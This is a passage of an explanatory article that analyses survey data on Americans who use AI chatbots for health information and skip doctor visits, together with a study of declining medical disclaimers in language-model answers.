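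The 14 percent who skipped a visit are a share of recent users, not of all adults. These recent users cannot be the same group as the quarter of US adults in the survey's headline, because 14 percent of that quarter (about 66 million people) is about 9 million, while Gallup estimates that 14 million people skipped a visit. The figures for individual topics, from West Health-Gallup's *Have ever used AI to gather health-related information about*, suggest a larger group.

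| Topic asked about in the past 30 days | All adults | Recent users | Implied share of adults who are recent users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutrition or exercise | 24% | 59% | 41% |
| Medication side effects | 18% | 46% | 39% |
| A diagnosis or medical condition | 15% | 38% | 39% |
| Mental health or emotional concerns | 10% | 24% | 42% |

The 14 percent who said they had skipped a visit were therefore probably 14 percent of a group that made up about 40 percent of adults. The group may be that large because people who did not think of a diet question as health advice said yes when the survey listed it. The number of people who answered the question about skipping a visit, 2,407, is also consistent with that estimate. About 5 percent of all US adults said they had skipped a visit because of AI.

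Cost and access seem to matter as well as trust. Among recent users, 27 percent said they used AI because they did not want to pay for a doctor's visit, and 16 percent because they could not see a provider. In households earning less than $24,000 a year, 32 percent of these users said they could not pay for a visit, compared with 2 percent in households earning $180,000 or more. Some of these people might have received no medical advice without AI.

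### Trust in surveys and trust in ratings

Recent users in the Gallup survey split almost evenly between trusting AI health information (33 percent), distrusting it (34 percent) and doing neither. Only 4 percent trusted it strongly. Participants in the MIT study seemed much more trusting, rating even low-accuracy AI answers around 4 out of 5 on average.

However, Gallup asked about AI health information in general, which may bring to mind news stories about errors. The MIT participants judged particular answers, which had no source label in Experiment 2. A person can distrust chatbots in general and still find a given answer convincing. People also do not seem to need strong trust to act on the information, since in the Gallup survey more than three times as many recent users skipped a visit as strongly trusted the information.

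A survey reported in November 2026 found that most Americans were comfortable with AI having a say in their care as long as humans kept oversight, and that patients were more comfortable with it than doctors were (Thompson, 2026, *Patients More Comfortable Than Doctors With AI-Driven Healthcare Decisions, Survey Finds*). The condition of oversight matters because a person who asks a chatbot at home has none.

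### What self-reports cannot show

West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* asked people whether there had been a time when they "did not go see a healthcare provider" they otherwise would have seen because of AI advice. To answer, people had to know what they would have done without the AI. Some may have been looking for a reason to stay at home, especially if a visit was expensive. An experiment can answer this better, because a control group shows what similar people do without a chatbot.

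The survey also can't show whether skipping the visit was a mistake. One person may have saved time and money because a chatbot correctly reassured them about a cold, while another may have delayed treatment for something serious, and both would have answered yes. Researchers would need medical records or a doctor's assessment of each case to tell the two apart.

Self-reports are least reliable for measuring overtrust. In the Gallup survey, 11 percent of recent users said AI had given them advice they believed was unsafe. Anyone who accepted unsafe advice without realizing it would have answered no, so the figure could be low because unsafe advice is rare or because people seldom recognize it. The survey also found that 22 percent said AI had helped them identify a health issue earlier, but few of them can have known when they would otherwise have found it.

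### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers used to be more common in chatbot answers. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) asked language models from five companies 500 medical questions, three times each. They defined a disclaimer as an explicit statement that the AI was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice.

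| Models from | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The researchers tested all the models between February and April 2025, so the years refer to the models, not to when people received the answers. The baseline is a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which gave disclaimers in 80.7 percent of its answers about mental health but only 0.3 percent of those about medicines. Rates also differed by company among the 2024 models, from 57.2 percent for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to 2.5 percent for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the 2025 models, these differences had almost vanished. The highest rate was 2.1 percent, and GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

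The count did not treat advice to see a doctor, a common form of caution, as a disclaimer, so the AI answer about marijuana and heart medication in the MIT study would have counted as having none. Advice to see a doctor may be more useful to a patient than a statement about what the AI is. Sharma and colleagues also accessed the models through the developer interface, and people using the companies' own apps may see other warnings.

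Pataranutaporn, one of the MIT study's lead researchers, told O'Donnell that removing disclaimers may be a way for companies to win users' trust, since people then worry less about false advice. Sharma and colleagues could not establish why the disclaimers declined, and did not test whether seeing one changes people's behavior. The label experiments suggest that a reminder would lower trust a little. It would probably lower trust in correct answers too, because a warning on every answer does not help readers work out which ones are wrong. People in the skin experiment already lost accuracy by not following the AI when it was right.
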